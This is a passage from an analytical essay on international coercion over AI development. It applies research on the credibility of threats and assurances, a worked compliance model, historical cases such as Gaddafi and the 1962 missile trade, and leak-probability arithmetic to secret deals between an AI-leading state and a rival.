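Even if a concession stayed completely secret, a rival would still worry about what the AI leader would demand next. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes this worry worse. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, which makes its threats more credible. But this also makes it easier for that state to threaten the target again after the target complies, so its assurances are less credible. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

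Cebul and colleagues tested the argument in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an invented crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam to divide a group of islands or had later pressed for more.

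| What respondents read about China | Belief in its threat (0 to 4) | Belief in its assurance (0 to 4) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| It had kept its earlier agreement | No clear change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made people less willing to resist overall. It made the assurance less believable, as the theory predicts, but the threat's added credibility outweighed that loss. Taken alone, this result suggests that superior power helps a coercer.

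Cebul and colleagues explain that the typical respondent thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more convincing. When a target already believes a threat, more power adds little to the threat's credibility but may keep weakening the assurance. Targets would probably already believe the threats of an AI leader with an overwhelming advantage. The respondents were also deciding about islands that their own country did not hold. A government that had to limit its own AI programme would have more to fear from later demands.

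To see what this does to a target's decision, the earlier condition for compliance needs two more terms. Let *r* be the probability that compliance leads to further demands that the target can't resist, and *f* the harm those demands would do. Let *p* be the probability that the coercer carries out its threat if the target refuses. The target complies only if

*v* + *k* + *r* × *f* < *p* × *w*.

Suppose the rival would lose 2 from meeting the demand itself, 3 from being seen to give in, and 10 from refusing if the AI leader carried out its threat. The rival thinks the leader is 90% likely to do so, which makes its expected loss from refusing 9. It would lose 20 if it could no longer resist.

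| Chance of further demands (*r*) | Expected cost of complying in public | Expected cost of complying in secret | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4 | Complies either way |
| 30% | 11 | 8 | Complies only in secret |
| 50% | 15 | 12 | Refuses either way |

In this example, a face-saving device changes whether the rival complies only when the chance of further demands, *r*, is between 20% and 35%. The rival would comply anyway if *r* were lower, and would still refuse if it were higher. An increase in the AI leader's power that made the threat completely certain would raise the rival's expected loss from refusing only from 9 to 10. If that increase also raised *r* from 30% to 50%, a rival that would have complied in secret would refuse.

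### Fighting over a small demand

A target that expects more demands may fight even when the current one is trivial. Suppose it would lose 2 by conceding each demand and 6 by going to war. It should concede one demand, or even two. But if it expects four, it would lose 8 by conceding them all, so it does better to fight over the first while it is still strong enough.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains such resistance as an investment in a reputation that will deter later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is often sufficient. The target expects the coercer to come back whether or not it concedes, so it gains nothing by conceding. They also summarise Sechser's later statistical work, which found that targets were more likely to resist coercers that were nearby, had attacked them before or could project power over long distances. An AI leader able to mount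 cyberattacks anywhere would in effect be close to every rival.

On either explanation, the audience the target worries about is the coercer. Two governments can hide a concession from voters, soldiers and allies, but the state that made the demand always knows it worked. The coercer may even learn more from a secret concession than from a public one. If the target's leader asks for secrecy because he could not survive exposure, the coercer learns that it could threaten to expose him next time.

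AI demands have two features that make this worse. Cebul and colleagues suggest that a concession reveals more about a target's resolve when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one. A demand to stop one training run closely resembles a demand to stop the next, or to hand over the chips. Complying with an AI demand can also change the balance of power. If a rival caps its computing power while the AI leader keeps building, the rival's position will weaken each year, and the leader will have less reason to keep a promise made when the gap was smaller.

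Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even if the AI leader's president is sincere, because the rival must consider what that president or a successor will want once the rival is too weak to object. According to Cebul and colleagues, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya asked the Americans more than once to promise that they would not try to remove him, and got that promise before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his government. Whether or not that broke the promise, most governments considering a similar offer will probably remember it.

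### Terms that might make restraint believable

An AI leader could still do a lot to get an agreement if it wanted one. According to the abstract of *Goliath's Curse*, even a target that cares about its reputation will give way if the coercer recognises that concern and offsets it with a side payment or a smaller demand. Sechser adds that military strength creates information problems, which helps explain why strong states often misjudge how much to offer or how far to reduce their demands.

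The AI leader could begin by leaving the rival's nuclear deterrent alone. A rival that keeps its submarines can refuse a later demand, so accepting the first one is less risky. In the example above, if this reduced the chance of further demands the rival could not refuse from 50% to 10%, it would comply even in public. The leader may therefore achieve more by making a small demand with a believable limit than by going to great lengths to disguise a large one.

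Limits on the AI leader itself could have a similar effect if they were hard to escape. In *AI 2027* the two countries enforce their treaty by gradually replacing their AI chips with new ones that can run only an AI system bound by its terms. Both replace them at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. Each can also leave some old chips unaccounted for, because once most chips on both sides run the new system, a government that wanted to attack would have to fight its own machines first. The design is fictional, and in the story it also enforces the secret bargain against China. But gradual, matching steps are an old idea in arms control, and they would reduce how much each side had to trust the other.

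Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals could also reassure the rival. If the AI leader agreed to keep its data centres above ground, the rival could still attack them if the promise proved false. Shared off-switches would give the rival a cheaper way to respond, with less risk of killing anyone. But the AI leader would have to accept being vulnerable, and a government that had just gained an overwhelming advantage might see no reason to.

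Shared benefits could compensate the rival for what it gave up. In the example with a 50% chance of further demands, a benefit worth more than 3 would be enough to make the rival comply in secret, and one worth more than 6 would be enough in public. An offer to hand over an algorithm is much easier to believe than an offer of access to an AI service that the leader runs on its own computers, because the leader can cut off access later but can't take back the algorithm. However, handing over an algorithm also gives away more of the lead.

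A powerful state can also build a record of restraint. Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and spent years reassuring other governments. They credit his diplomacy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for several decades, until his successors undid his work. In their experiment, a record of keeping one agreement made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat.

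But they acknowledge that a good record mainly eases doubts about a state's intentions. It solves a commitment problem only if the state would lose a lot by spoiling the record. An AI leader that expects to be able to impose its will on everyone soon would not lose much, unlike a coercer that expects to need other countries' cooperation for decades.

A public promise not to demand more might help, because breaking it would hurt the AI leader's president politically at home. In a model from Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, which Cebul and colleagues discuss, leaders incur an audience cost if they break a public assurance. But the promise would also reveal that the president had already demanded something, which is awkward if the rival's leader wants to hide the threat. To avoid this, he could make the promise in general terms, or as part of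 a treaty that binds both countries, without mentioning what he had said in private.

### The AI leader's own voters

The terms most likely to satisfy the rival may be unpopular in the AI leader's country. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which is sympathetic to Plan A, describes it as a deal in which the United States agrees to regulate frontier AI jointly with China. A Chinese leader could quote that description at home with some pride, but an American president's opponents could quote it as proof that he had thrown away the country's lead.

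Friedman expects generous terms to fail in Washington, while in *AI 2027* most Americans support talks and later welcome the treaty. Both may be right if voters like the idea of a deal but Congress, the military and the AI companies dislike the details. The scenario's treaty appears to give both countries almost everything they want, so it is weak evidence of how voters would react to a painful concession.

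Experiments on disputes unrelated to AI suggest that a president would do better to propose a compromise than to accept someone else's, and that a hawk would have more freedom to compromise than a dove. The stakes of AI could change this pattern. Voters who fear losing control of AI may see a mutual pause as protection, whereas those who mainly fear China may see it as a gift to China.

A president who expects opposition at home could keep his concessions secret, as Kennedy did. He might publicly announce inspections and privately promise to share algorithms or not to develop some new weapon. Secrecy would protect the president but deprive the rival's leader of his best defence, because he could not tell his public what he had obtained in return. This may matter less to a leader who controls the press, though the officials who can remove him would still want to know.

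### When a secret deal comes out

An AI agreement would probably involve far more people than the missile trade did. Engineers would notice that a training run had stopped, chip suppliers would lose orders, and auditors would have to know what to look for. Many of these people would work for private companies and could change jobs or move abroad.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If nine people know, as on the American side in 1962, the chance of a leak within a year is about 9%. If 200 know, it is about 87%. With nine people, the chance rises to 36% over five years. In the earlier example of a private threat, the target complied only if the chance of exposure was below 20%. By that standard, nine people could keep a one-year secret about a training run but not a five-year secret about a cap on computing power.

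The two governments could reduce the risk by telling most people only part of what happened. Staff at a data centre might know that a run had ended without knowing that a foreign government had demanded it. Auditors might believe they were enforcing an ordinary safety agreement. Hiding the threat is easier than hiding the limits it produced, and may be enough for the rival's leader, since his public could accept the same limits if they seemed to be his own policy.

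Exposure would do more damage to a lasting agreement than to a single act. The last Jupiter missile left Turkey in 1963, so later revelations could embarrass people but could not undo the exchange. If a secret cap on computing power became public in its second year, the rival's leader might have to renounce it to stay in office. The AI leader would then face a public refusal and pressure to carry out its threat, and critics might also attack its president for what he had promised in return. A secret deal that avoided a confrontation at the start could therefore cause a public one later.

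The order of the steps affects how dangerous a leak would be. If the rival had shut down its largest data centres before the AI leader delivered anything, a leak would leave the rival humiliated and weaker. If the two had moved in small matching steps, they would have lost about the same amount when the news broke, and each could resume its programme from roughly where it had started. They could also agree in advance on a public version of the terms to release if the secret came out, much as Kennedy kept a United Nations appeal in reserve in 1962.
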